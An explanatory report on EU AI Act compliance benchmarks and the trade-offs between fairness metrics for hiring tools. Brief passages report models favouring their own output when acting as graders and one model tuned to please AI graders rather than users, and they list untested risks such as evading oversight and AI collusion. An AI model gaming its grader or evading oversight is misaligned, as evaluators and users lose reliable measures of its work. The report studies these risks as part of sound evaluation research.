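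None of this produces a single validity score, so the vendor has to argue for the tool's validity from several kinds of evidence. For this tool, job performance is closer to what the employer wants to know, but the data are limited and cover only applicants who were hired. A careful vendor would report both tests, explain which it relied on and why, and give recall for each group large enough to measure.

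### COMPL-AI

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, October 2024) was the first attempt at this kind of translation for the whole Act. It turned the Act's demands on large language models into technical requirements and linked those to existing benchmarks. The team came from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI.

The framework has three levels. The first consists of six principles from the Act's recitals, such as transparency and technical robustness. The second has 18 technical requirements, and the third has benchmarks for 12 of them. The principle of human oversight has no technical requirement because it concerns how people use a system, not just the model.

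Robustness is an example of how the levels connect. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness and resilience to errors and faults. COMPL-AI turns this into a requirement called "robustness and predictability". One of its tests gives a model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, then repeats them with spelling mistakes, different dialects or paraphrases and measures how much performance changes. Other tests check whether the model responds to small but important changes in a text, or whether its answers are consistent. Each benchmark gives a score from 0 to 1, and COMPL-AI averages the scores at each level.

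Guldimann and colleagues tested 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and several of Meta's Llama models.

| Principle | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Privacy and data governance | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Transparency | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Social and environmental well-being | 0.96 | 0.99 |
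| Overall | 0.72 | 0.84 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored highest overall, and smaller models generally did badly on robustness. The high privacy scores mainly reflect a weak test. Without access to the training data, the researchers could only check whether models reproduced certain books or personal details, and every model got full marks on the personal details test. Guldimann and colleagues called the privacy and copyright benchmarks largely ineffective.

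The fairness tests use tasks very different from hiring. One checks whether a person's sex affects the model's judgement of their income, and another checks whether the model gives similar recommendations to different kinds of people.

The choice of what to average also affects the ranking. The overall scores in the table average the five principles, which puts the model Yi-34B (0.75) ahead of Mixtral-8x7B (0.74). Guldimann and colleagues also published an average over the technical requirements, which puts Mixtral (0.69) ahead of Yi (0.68). They gave everything equal weight because the Act doesn't rank its requirements, but they still had to choose whether to weight the principles or the technical requirements equally.

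COMPL-AI had no benchmark for six requirements. Corrigibility, roughly how easily people can correct or reverse what a system does, had no clear technical definition. Explainability had no adequate tools, since a language model can give an explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. COMPL-AI covered the other four, including environmental impact, with forms and summaries. It also had no pass marks, and Guldimann and colleagues wrote that they can't turn the scores into conclusions about compliance until official standards exist.

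### COMPL-AI in use at a bank

INSAIT counted 27 benchmarks in its launch announcement. All 12 models are now several generations old, but the COMPL-AI framework is still in use. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery et al., 2026) describes a dashboard that staff at the French bank BNP Paribas use to review language models before deployment. The dashboard keeps COMPL-AI's 18 requirements, and two years on, benchmarks still cover only 12 of them.

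The dashboard also combines four scores into a "Trust Factor" out of 100, with a top band that starts at 70 and works roughly as a pass mark. Resistance to cyberattack counts for 35%, toxicity for 25%, and privacy and robustness for 20% each. Quériaux and colleagues tested four small open models, which scored between 58.9 and 67.0, so none reached the top band. With equal weights, as in COMPL-AI, three of the four would have reached it. Quériaux and colleagues describe the bands as policy choices, not properties of the Act.

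Two of the four scores were no use for comparing the models. Every model got 1.000 for robustness because the software had fallen back on a simpler check, and 0.728 for privacy because that test scanned made-up banking documents instead of the model. The dashboard labels the robustness score as a fallback, but a manager who looked only at the Trust Factor wouldn't see that label.

In a small study, ten employees, nine of them AI researchers, answered 42 of 60 questions about an evaluation correctly with the dashboard, compared with 27 of 60 with the raw files. But only three correctly identified how many benchmarks had run with the dashboard, compared with seven with the files. That difference could be chance, though it makes sense that a summary would hide how much testing was done.

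### Bench-2-CoP

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) took popular tests and checked which legal concerns they covered, whereas COMPL-AI had started from the law and looked for tests. *Bench-2-CoP* drew its list of concerns from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which lists 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and nine propensities, or tendencies, such as making things up.

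The researchers gathered 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had an AI model label each question with every capability and propensity it tested. To check the labels, human experts first classified a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark, and settled disagreements by discussion. Of the three AI models compared with the experts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini then labelled the full set.

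| Capability or propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false things as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |
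| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems | 0 |

Large benchmarks dominate these totals, so Prandi and colleagues also worked out each category's share within every benchmark and averaged the shares. Hallucination still came first, at 61.6%, followed by unreliability at 31.2% and bias at 17.2%. The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels.

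The large question counts overstate how much is tested. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where any factual question counted because a wrong answer would be a false statement. This treats not knowing an answer the same as making one up. One benchmark, BBQ, supplied about 96% of the bias questions. Another 9,502 questions were counted as tests of whether models can handle images and other media, but most only described a picture in words.

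The validation is also weaker for rare categories than the kappa values suggest. With five autonomy questions in almost 195,000, the experts' sample probably contained none, so it couldn't test whether Gemini would recognise one. Some labels also look doubtful. In Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert-written questions, Gemini labelled 1,852 questions as testing hallucination and the same number as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. It may have attached both labels to the same questions almost automatically.

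Even so, the zeros are believable, because a multiple-choice exam is a poor way to find out whether a model would hide its actions from the people supervising it. The result applies only to these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and SecureBio's biological-risk tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic had reported using. They also acknowledge that companies commission specialised and often confidential evaluations. Their conclusion that public benchmarks can't demonstrate compliance on their own is well supported.

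### Which requirements translate well

Some duties are quite easy to turn into tests. The Act requires systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI, and COMPL-AI tests for something close to this with 74 yes-or-no questions, some of them misleading, that check whether a model ever claims to be human. Energy use is also easy to measure because it is a physical quantity, but the measurement may cover only part of the requirement. The BNP Paribas dashboard recorded 0.0169 kWh for one evaluation of a Llama model, which does not include the energy used to train the model.

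Other requirements are hard to turn into tests for one of two reasons. Explainability has no good measure yet, though research may produce one. Accuracy is often straightforward to measure, but people have to agree on which errors matter and how many are tolerable, and better benchmarks won't settle that. Fairness depends on similar judgments that benchmarks can't settle, and reasonable fairness metrics can also conflict with each other.

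JTC 21's drafts mostly leave those decisions to the provider. In February 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, one draft covered both accuracy and robustness. The committee has since separated them. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* dates the accuracy project from 4 August 2026, and DIN gives the robustness project the same date. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the new accuracy draft as not specific to any sector. The draft is therefore unlikely to contain a pass mark for hiring software.

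Bisconti and Galisai think general standards should set out methods and evidence and leave thresholds to separate standards for each sector, because a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. That is sensible, but none of the AI Act drafts that JTC 21 described in February was specific to hiring. Until a hiring standard exists, the vendor will choose its own threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to concentrate on how providers select, measure and document their metrics. That would still help, because a regulator could challenge a written reason for preferring recruiters' choices to job performance.

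Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to look for bias in their data and reduce it, as *Standardised bias?* explains. To compare results between groups, a provider may need sensitive information about applicants. The July 2026 amendment widened the legal basis for some of this processing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, covers bias that the provider or the organisation using the system doesn't want, judged by their own specification of the system.

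Engineers need a specification to test against. But suppose the vendor specifies that its tool should reproduce recruiters' past choices, and those recruiters avoided people with career gaps. The vendor could argue that the tool works as specified, even if the preference mostly harms women who took time off to raise children. Discrimination law would still apply, but the test might not flag the problem. DIN lists an edition of the bias draft dated November 2026, so people outside the committee can now read how it handles cases like this.

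## Why naming a fairness metric settles an ethical question

Before an engineer can test a CV-screening tool for bias, someone has to decide what should be equal between groups of applicants. The four-fifths rule and demographic parity both compare selection rates, which don't measure whether the tool judged applicants correctly. Other metrics do, but they can give results that conflict with the selection rates and with each other.

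### Error rates for a yes-or-no decision

Suppose the employer could find out which applicants would do the job well. The tool either advances or rejects each applicant, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Tool rejects | Tool advances |
|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well | False negative | True positive |
| Would not do the job well | True negative | False positive |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool rejects, or 100% minus recall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it advances. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of applicants advanced by the tool who are suitable.

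These measures matter to different people. A suitable applicant is hurt most by a high FNR. A recruiter who interviews everyone the tool advances cares about PPV, because it is the share of interviews worth holding. A false positive in hiring mostly wastes the recruiter's time, but in a criminal court, where "positive" usually means high risk, it can keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended.

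It seems reasonable to ask that a fair tool have the same FNR, FPR and PPV for every group. Usually no tool can.

### The impossibility result

The obstacle is the base rate, p, here the share of a group's applicants who are suitable. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, with 50 suitable in group A and 20 in group B. Suppose also that the tool has a false negative rate (FNR) of 20% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 80% for both groups.

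In group A, the tool advances 40 of the 50 suitable applicants. If 80% of the people it advances are suitable, it must advance 50 people in total, including 10 of the 50 unsuitable applicants. Its false positive rate is therefore 20%. In group B, the tool advances 16 of the 20 suitable applicants. If 80% of the people it advances are again suitable, it must advance 20 in total, including four of the 80 unsuitable applicants, for a false positive rate of 5%.

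No change to the software could close this gap while the other two measures stayed as they are. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

It follows from the definitions. In a group of N people, the tool advances N × p × (1 − FNR) suitable people. For each suitable person advanced, it also advances (1 − PPV) / PPV unsuitable people, so multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives. Dividing that number by the number of unsuitable people in the group, N × (1 − p), gives the FPR.

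If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, only p / (1 − p) can differ. This ratio is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so group A's FPR must be four times group B's. The FPRs can match only if the base rates are equal or the tool never advances an unsuitable applicant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the second exception as a perfect classifier, which is slightly too strict because a tool with no false positives could still reject some suitable people.

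Tools that give each applicant a score, such as a 70% chance of doing the job well, have the same problem. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) examines three conditions for such scores. The first is calibration, which means that in each group, about 70% of the people who score 70% turn out to be suitable. The second is that suitable people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unsuitable people do too. The paper proves that a tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or both groups have the same proportion of suitable people.

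Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If suitable people score x on average and unsuitable people score y, then p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p(1 − x + y) = y. When x and y are the same for two groups with different base rates, this equation can hold for each group only if both sides are zero. Then y is 0 and x is 1, which means prediction is perfect.

Settling for approximate fairness doesn't help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only when its predictions are nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The proof also applies to scores that people assign, so the employer can't avoid the problem by going back to human recruiters.

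### The argument over COMPAS

Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, meaning that the PPVs were similar.

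Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County and found support for both claims. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those base rates, her formula implies that equal PPVs and FNRs would make the FPR about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was larger because the FNRs differed too. Black reoffenders were about half as likely as white reoffenders to have been rated low-risk. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high risk" too low, but a large imbalance remained at the higher cut-off they preferred.

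So the two sides could agree on the data and still disagree about which numbers should be equal. More data would not have settled the disagreement. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

### Demographic parity conflicts with these measures too

In the hiring example, the tool advances 50 people from group A and 20 from group B, so group B's impact ratio is 0.4. That is half the four-fifths threshold, even though the tool has the same PPV and FNR for both groups. The employer could advance more people from group B, but that would change the other measures.

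| | Suitable people advanced | Unsuitable people advanced | FNR | FPR | PPV | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 20% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Group B, with A's PPV and FNR | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 20% | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| Group B, with A's FNR and FPR | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 20% | 20% | 50% | 32% |
| Group B, with A's selection rate | 20 of 20 | 30 of 80 | 0% | 38% | 40% | 50% |

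In the best case, shown in the last row, the tool finds every suitable person in group B, but most of the people it advances from that group are still unsuitable. The employer could instead reach parity by advancing only 20 people from group A, but would then have to reject at least 30 of that group's 50 suitable applicants.

Equal error rates don't produce equal selection rates either. A group's selection rate is the average of the rates at which the tool advances suitable and unsuitable people, weighted by their shares of the group. If those shares differ between groups, the selection rates can match only if the tool advances suitable and unsuitable people equally often, as a lottery would. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits Barocas and colleagues with the general result that no two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration can hold together when base rates differ.

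An employer can equalise error rates across groups by using a separate cut-off score for each, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes. But two applicants with the same score could then get different results because of their group, which might itself be unlawful discrimination.

### Whether the base rates are right

All of this assumes that the base rates are right, but an employer can estimate them only from its own records. Suppose 50 people in group B would do the job well, but prejudiced managers would give only 20 of them a good rating. The employer would calculate an FNR of 20% from those ratings. But the tool advances only 20 people from group B, so it rejects at least 30 of the 50 suitable ones, and the true FNR is at least 60%. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a better result on a fairness metric doesn't show that the outcome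 is just if the "correct" answers came from discriminatory judgements. The COMPAS figures raise a similar concern, because arrests depend on whom the police choose to arrest as well as on who commits crimes.

Demographic parity can be measured without records of who was suitable, so it appeals to people who distrust those records. People who trust them may attribute a gap in selection rates to real differences in training or experience. A model can also produce equal selection rates while applying different rules to each group. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes how this happens when a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the effects cancel out.

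The choice of metric therefore depends partly on why one thinks the groups differ, and partly on who should bear the cost of mistakes.

### What a standard decides by naming a metric, or none

A standard that requires equal selection rates puts equal access to interviews ahead of equal accuracy. One that requires equal false negative rates prioritizes giving suitable applicants in each group the same chance of being selected, and one that requires equal positive predictive values prioritizes making a "yes" equally reliable for each group. New York City's law on hiring software uses selection rates. Whoever writes one of these metrics into a rule ranks these aims, even if they think they are only choosing a formula.

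If the standard names no metric, the vendor or its auditor ranks the fairness metrics instead. In the example, the vendor could truthfully advertise that its tool has identical PPVs and FNRs for both groups, while a critic could truthfully report an impact ratio of 0.4.

Standards bodies have mostly left the choice of metric open. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) covers demographic parity, equality of opportunity (equal FNRs), predictive equality (equal FPRs) and equalised odds (equal FNRs and FPRs), and has a section for other metrics. According to *Standardised bias?*, two later European documents, on data quality and on unwanted bias, avoid directly addressing what bias is and how to reduce it properly. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that EU standardisation typically stays away from hard normative questions. The draft European standard on bias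 seems to fit this pattern, since it relies partly on the company's own specification.

*Standardised bias?* describes the drafters' difficult position. If they answer the ethical question themselves, people can fairly question their authority to do so, but groups with opposing interests may never agree on an answer. Vague wording gives companies little guidance, while detailed wording may not suit the many different systems that the AI Act covers.

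### The case for naming metrics

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Act's lack of quantifiable fairness metrics exposes companies to liability and will deter investment. A company can't know whether it has done enough if a regulator may later judge it by a metric it never tested. Named metrics would also let buyers compare products and make it harder for a vendor to publish only its best result.

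One proposal is a public dashboard where companies would report standardised metrics every year, with a flag showing whether anyone had audited the figures. The metrics would include demographic parity, equality of opportunity and equalised odds. But users would still choose which criteria to apply, so the proposal standardises how companies report fairness more than how people judge it.

Even the reporting would need careful definitions. Teodorescu and colleagues define equalised odds as equal true positive rates and equal false negative rates. Those two rates add up to 100%, so if one is equal between groups, the other must be too. Their definition is therefore equivalent to equality of opportunity, while the usual one also requires equal false positive rates. In the earlier example, groups A and B would meet this definition but not the usual one.

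### The case for leaving it to context

The right metric may depend on what happens after the tool gives its answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone, and calibration for a risk score that a doctor interprets. A general standard that named one of these metrics would be wrong for many of the systems it covered.

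*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) bases its case on EU discrimination law. Courts decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is, what evidence to accept and whether the employer's rule was justified. The law deliberately avoids fixed thresholds, because the seriousness of a disparity depends on the kind of harm and the affected group's history. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality". They argue that only courts and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to settle such questions, so developers shouldn't settle them in code.

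*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) adds that moral assumptions often stay implicit in courts' reasoning as well as in fairness metrics. For example, the language of some European judgments implies a test that Wachter and colleagues call negative dominance, under which there is a disparity only if the protected group makes up most of the people harmed. This worked fairly well in early cases about women, who are about half the population, but it works badly for minorities. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 black employees, and a new rule harms all 10 black employees. If it also harms 10 white employees, black employees are no longer the majority of those harmed, and the company passes. Under demographic parity, the company would pass only if the rule harmed all 100 white employees too.

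Wachter and colleagues worry that, without a common measure, companies will pick the metric that suits them. They propose standardising the evidence and leaving the judgement to the courts. They recommend conditional demographic disparity, which compares groups' outcomes among people who share a relevant characteristic.

For example, suppose 100 men and 100 women each apply for one of two jobs at the same company. The engineering job attracts 80 men and 20 women, and the tool advances 60% of applicants. The office job attracts 20 men and 80 women, and the tool advances 20%. If men and women advance at the same rate within each job, the tool advances 52 men and 28 women. The overall impact ratio is 0.54, even though there is no disparity within either job.

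This measure doesn't need records of who would have performed well, which makes it practical for hiring. But someone still has to decide which characteristics applicants must share to be compared. Comparing people who applied for the same job seems fair, but comparing only those with equally long career gaps could hide discrimination against mothers. A court can consider that objection in a particular case, so it makes sense to treat the measure as evidence rather than a pass mark.

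### The case for setting priorities in law

Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, put more of the blame on lawmakers. They imagine a court choosing among three tools that predict whether a defendant would be dangerous if released before trial. The first is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk for black defendants and for men. The second makes errors at the same rate for each group but is slightly less accurate for everyone. The third matches the first's accuracy and the second's equal error rates, but needs more sensitive personal data. None of the government frameworks they examined would settle which tool the court should buy.

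They call it an abdication when lawmakers demand accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias without ranking them, then criticise companies for falling short on whichever one attracts attention. If lawmakers set these priorities in advance, companies would know what to aim for, and voters would know whom to hold responsible for the choice.

Bambauer and Zarsky doubt that this will happen soon, because any explicit ranking upsets somebody. In the meantime, they would treat almost any conscientious and well-considered trade-off as "fair enough". They would still condemn needless unfairness. For example, one medical tool used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. It underestimated the needs of Black patients, who had often received less treatment than equally ill white patients. A better measure of illness could have made the tool both fairer and more accurate.

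That distinction is useful because it stops a company from defending a plain mistake as a trade-off. But the "fair enough" test does little to protect applicants. Almost any vendor could write a thoughtful defence of the metric its tool did best on. If the vendor hadn't committed to a metric before the test, a regulator would struggle to show that it chose that one for the result.

Legislators may also be more capable of choosing than Bambauer and Zarsky suggest. New York City picked a metric for one kind of decision, which is much easier than ranking every aim for every AI system. For hiring, a narrow public rule on which comparisons to report and which errors matter most seems better than letting each vendor decide, as long as a court can still find discrimination the metric misses.

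### Language models and decisions that nobody can count

Error rates and selection rates can only be calculated from decisions. An employer that uses a large language model to reject CVs can calculate them as it would for any other tool. But a model that drafts a reference or answers a question about careers produces text, often with no acceptance or rejection to record.

For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards about how far international standards could make language models fairer. They chose people with varied roles, including some from organisations that compete with the traditional standards bodies. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

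Most of the work on measuring bias concerns systems that sort people or things into categories. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), for example, covers systems that sort things into categories or predict numbers, but not systems that write text. A tester comparing the job references a model writes for male and female employees would first have to decide what to measure, such as how often the model calls someone brilliant, how often it mentions their family, or how long the references are. Each choice reflects a view about which differences are harmful. The same model may also answer medical questions and tutor children, where other differences matter.

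The interviewees generally thought standards could help, but many doubted that standards bodies were equipped to deal with values. These bodies expect members to argue on technical grounds and reach a consensus, and ISO's standards take 18 to 36 months to develop. Countries also have different equality laws. One interviewee said it would be illegal in the UK to deploy a standard that followed the US four-fifths rule. Roberts and Ziosi don't explain why. The interviewee may have meant selecting people by group to reach the ratio, since calculating it is unlikely to be the problem.

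Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional bodies should focus on well-established problems and on higher-level standards for processes and management. They would leave detailed technical specifications to faster organisations, such as government AI safety institutes and industry consortia like MLCommons, which produces benchmarks.

This is a sensible way to keep up with the technology, but it would also give the ethical choice to whoever writes the specifications. Roberts and Ziosi found that civil society is already underrepresented in the traditional bodies, and that the newer organisations work more closely with AI companies. A consortium could publish a bias test within months and decide which harms matter by choosing what to count, without needing national delegations to agree. A government institute would at least answer to elected politicians for that choice.

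## How robust different metrics are

A fairness metric can give a misleading number even when a regulator, a vendor and an applicant all agree to use it. A metric is robust if it barely changes when something irrelevant does, such as which month's applications an auditor counts. Many metrics are not robust, even when nobody is trying to cheat.

### Small samples

In the hiring example, the tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.8. Another 200 similar applicants would probably have produced a different ratio by chance. A 95% confidence interval shows how far 0.8 might be from the tool's long-run ratio. If auditors tested many such samples and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the long-run ratio.

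Statisticians usually do this calculation on the logarithm of the ratio, because ratios aren't symmetric around 1. They can't go below 0 but have no upper limit, and the reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, not 1.2. On a log scale, 0.8 and 1.25 are the same distance from 1.

- The natural logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223.
- Its standard error is √(1/40 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100) = √0.025 = 0.158, where 40 and 50 are the numbers advanced and 100 is the size of each group.
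- The interval on the log scale is −0.223 ± 1.96 × 0.158, or −0.533 to 0.087.
- Converting back gives e^−0.533 = 0.59 and e^0.087 = 1.09.

So the data are compatible with a tool that advances women at about three-fifths of the men's rate and with one that slightly favours women. With 10,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the standard error is a tenth as large and the interval runs from 0.78 to 0.83. The employer can then be sure that the tool advances women less often, but still can't tell whether the ratio is above or below the four-fifths threshold.

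*Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) builds the interval differently, putting the same margin on either side of the ratio itself, which gives about 0.55 to 1.05 here. This method relies on a large sample. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) shows that it can fail when the denominator is close to zero. In an example limited to people above a wage threshold, raising the threshold left fewer people, and the lower end of the interval became negative even though the true value had to be between 0 and 1. The log method never gives a negative ratio, but it fails if nobody in a group is advanced.

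The four-fifths rule compares the ratio of two groups' selection rates with 0.8 and makes no allowance for chance, so it produces many false alarms in small samples. Suppose a tool advances half of all men and half of all women in the long run. With 100 applicants of each sex, one sex's rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's about 12% of the time.

*AgentFairBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents discriminate, and only one of its 34 comparisons fell below the four-fifths threshold. In a hiring task, a Sonnet model selected 50.0% of candidates with names that suggested white men and 64.6% of those with names that suggested Black women, a ratio of 0.774. A randomisation test also found a difference after correction for multiple tests, so it may well be real. But the candidates came from 24 invented profiles, and the paper treats the ratio as a screening statistic that reveals little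 about any deployed system. It adds that the four-fifths rule ignores sampling error, which makes the rule easy to enforce but also easy to trigger with so few profiles.

That is true of the ratio, but the regulation, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), lets agencies look beyond it. If the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may consider results over a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. They may also treat a gap smaller than the threshold as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

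A significance test has the opposite weakness, because in a large sample it can flag even a small difference. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women, selection rates of 50% and 48.5% differ significantly even though the impact ratio is 0.97. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relied on the ratio because minor differences were significant in its sample of thousands.

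*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) counts a disparity as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and a test statistic comparing the two selection rates is at least 1.96. In the example with 100 applicants of each sex, advancing 39 women gives a ratio of 0.78 but a statistic of only 1.57. The disparity meets both conditions only if the employer advances 36 women or fewer. Requiring both prevents many false alarms, but a small employer's biased tool could go unnoticed for years.

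### Cut-off scores

Most screening tools give each applicant a score, and the employer sets the passing score. The impact ratio depends heavily on where it is set. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the women's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower.

| Cut-off | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the men's average | 84% | 77% | 0.92 |
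| The men's average | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| One standard deviation above | 16% | 11% | 0.67 |
| Two standard deviations above | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.54 |

The tool and the applicants are the same in every row. A vendor could honestly report a ratio of 0.92 from a test with a lenient cut-off, while a customer who sets a strict cut-off for a popular vacancy could get 0.54 from the same software. A strict cut-off also makes the ratio less certain, because fewer people advance. If 16 of 100 men and 11 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 0.69, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.41.

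The difference between the average scores stays at a quarter of a standard deviation whatever the cut-off, so it is useful to report alongside the ratio. But applicants are affected by the tool's decisions rather than its average scores, so a buyer would do better with ratios at several cut-offs, including the one it plans to use.

### Applicants who differ from the test population

An impact ratio can also change because the mix of applicants changes. Suppose a tool advances 60% of applicants who have a relevant degree and 20% of those who don't, regardless of sex. In the vendor's test data, half the men and half the women have the degree, so the tool advances 40% of each group and the ratio is 1.

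At the employer that buys the tool, 75% of male applicants have the degree but only 50% of female applicants do. The tool now advances 50% of the men and 40% of the women, a ratio of 0.8. If only 25% of the women had the degree, the ratio would be 0.6. Whether these gaps are unfair depends on whether the job really needs the degree, which can't be determined from the vendor's perfect ratio.

Measures of correctness can shift too. Even if a tool's error rates stay the same, its positive predictive value falls where fewer applicants are suitable, as it did for group B in the earlier example. Error rates are more likely to carry over to a new employer, but only if that employer's suitable and unsuitable applicants resemble those in the test.

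### Groups hidden inside other groups

Suppose 400 people apply for a job: 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women. The tool advances every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| All applicants | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

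The impact ratio is exactly 1 by both sex and race, yet the tool has selected no Black women or white men. Kearns and colleagues named this problem fairness gerrymandering and studied it in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017).

An auditor could check each combination of race and sex, but the number of combinations grows fast as characteristics are added. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for a mistreated subgroup is computationally equivalent to the known machine learning problem of finding a rule that predicts slightly better than chance. In the example, neither sex nor race alone helps predict whom the tool will advance, but a rule that combines them predicts every decision and identifies the groups the tool shuts out.

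That problem is hard in the worst case, but *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains that standard machine-learning methods usually make it manageable. Kearns and colleagues also devised a training method in which one algorithm improves the tool while another keeps looking for the worst-treated subgroup. This seems necessary, because in later experiments described in the same paper, common techniques for making models fairer often satisfied the test for each characteristic separately but left substantial disparities between combined groups.

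Chance differences are again a problem when groups are small. Suppose a tool advances exactly half of every group in the long run, and an auditor looks at four groups of 50 people. The lowest selection rate will be less than four-fifths of the highest roughly two-thirds of the time. An auditor who checks enough subgroups will nearly always find one that seems badly treated. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* had a similar problem because it examined many separate positions, as well as the totals for each type of occupation. It reported the share of positions with adverse impact before and after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among flagged positions.

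### Wording, answer keys and AI graders

The wording of a benchmark can introduce errors into its results. COMPL-AI tested for this by adding spelling mistakes and paraphrases to exam questions, but the instructions around a question can matter too. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning benchmarks, changed its default instructions for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games (*Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). The new instructions invite the model to carry notes forward and explain that the software will execute the last action the model mentions. Without that explanation, a model could choose the right move, then mention a worse one and lose the game for a reason that has little to do with its reasoning ability.

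Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key to a 1,000-question benchmark has 30 mistakes. These could account for at most 30 of the 400 apparent errors made by a model that scores 60%, but up to 30 of the 40 made by a model that scores 96%. A model that got everything right would score only 97%, and one that had learned the mistaken answers could score higher.

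Many benchmarks now ask for reports or computer code instead of a multiple-choice answer, and developers often use another AI model to grade them, so the grader's preferences affect the score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that when the research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, the models preferred their own output to better human work. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at producing what an AI grader would like, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, but the problem is plausible. Testers can check for it by having people grade a sample of the answers and reporting how often they agree with the AI grader.

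### The same model at 70% and 100%

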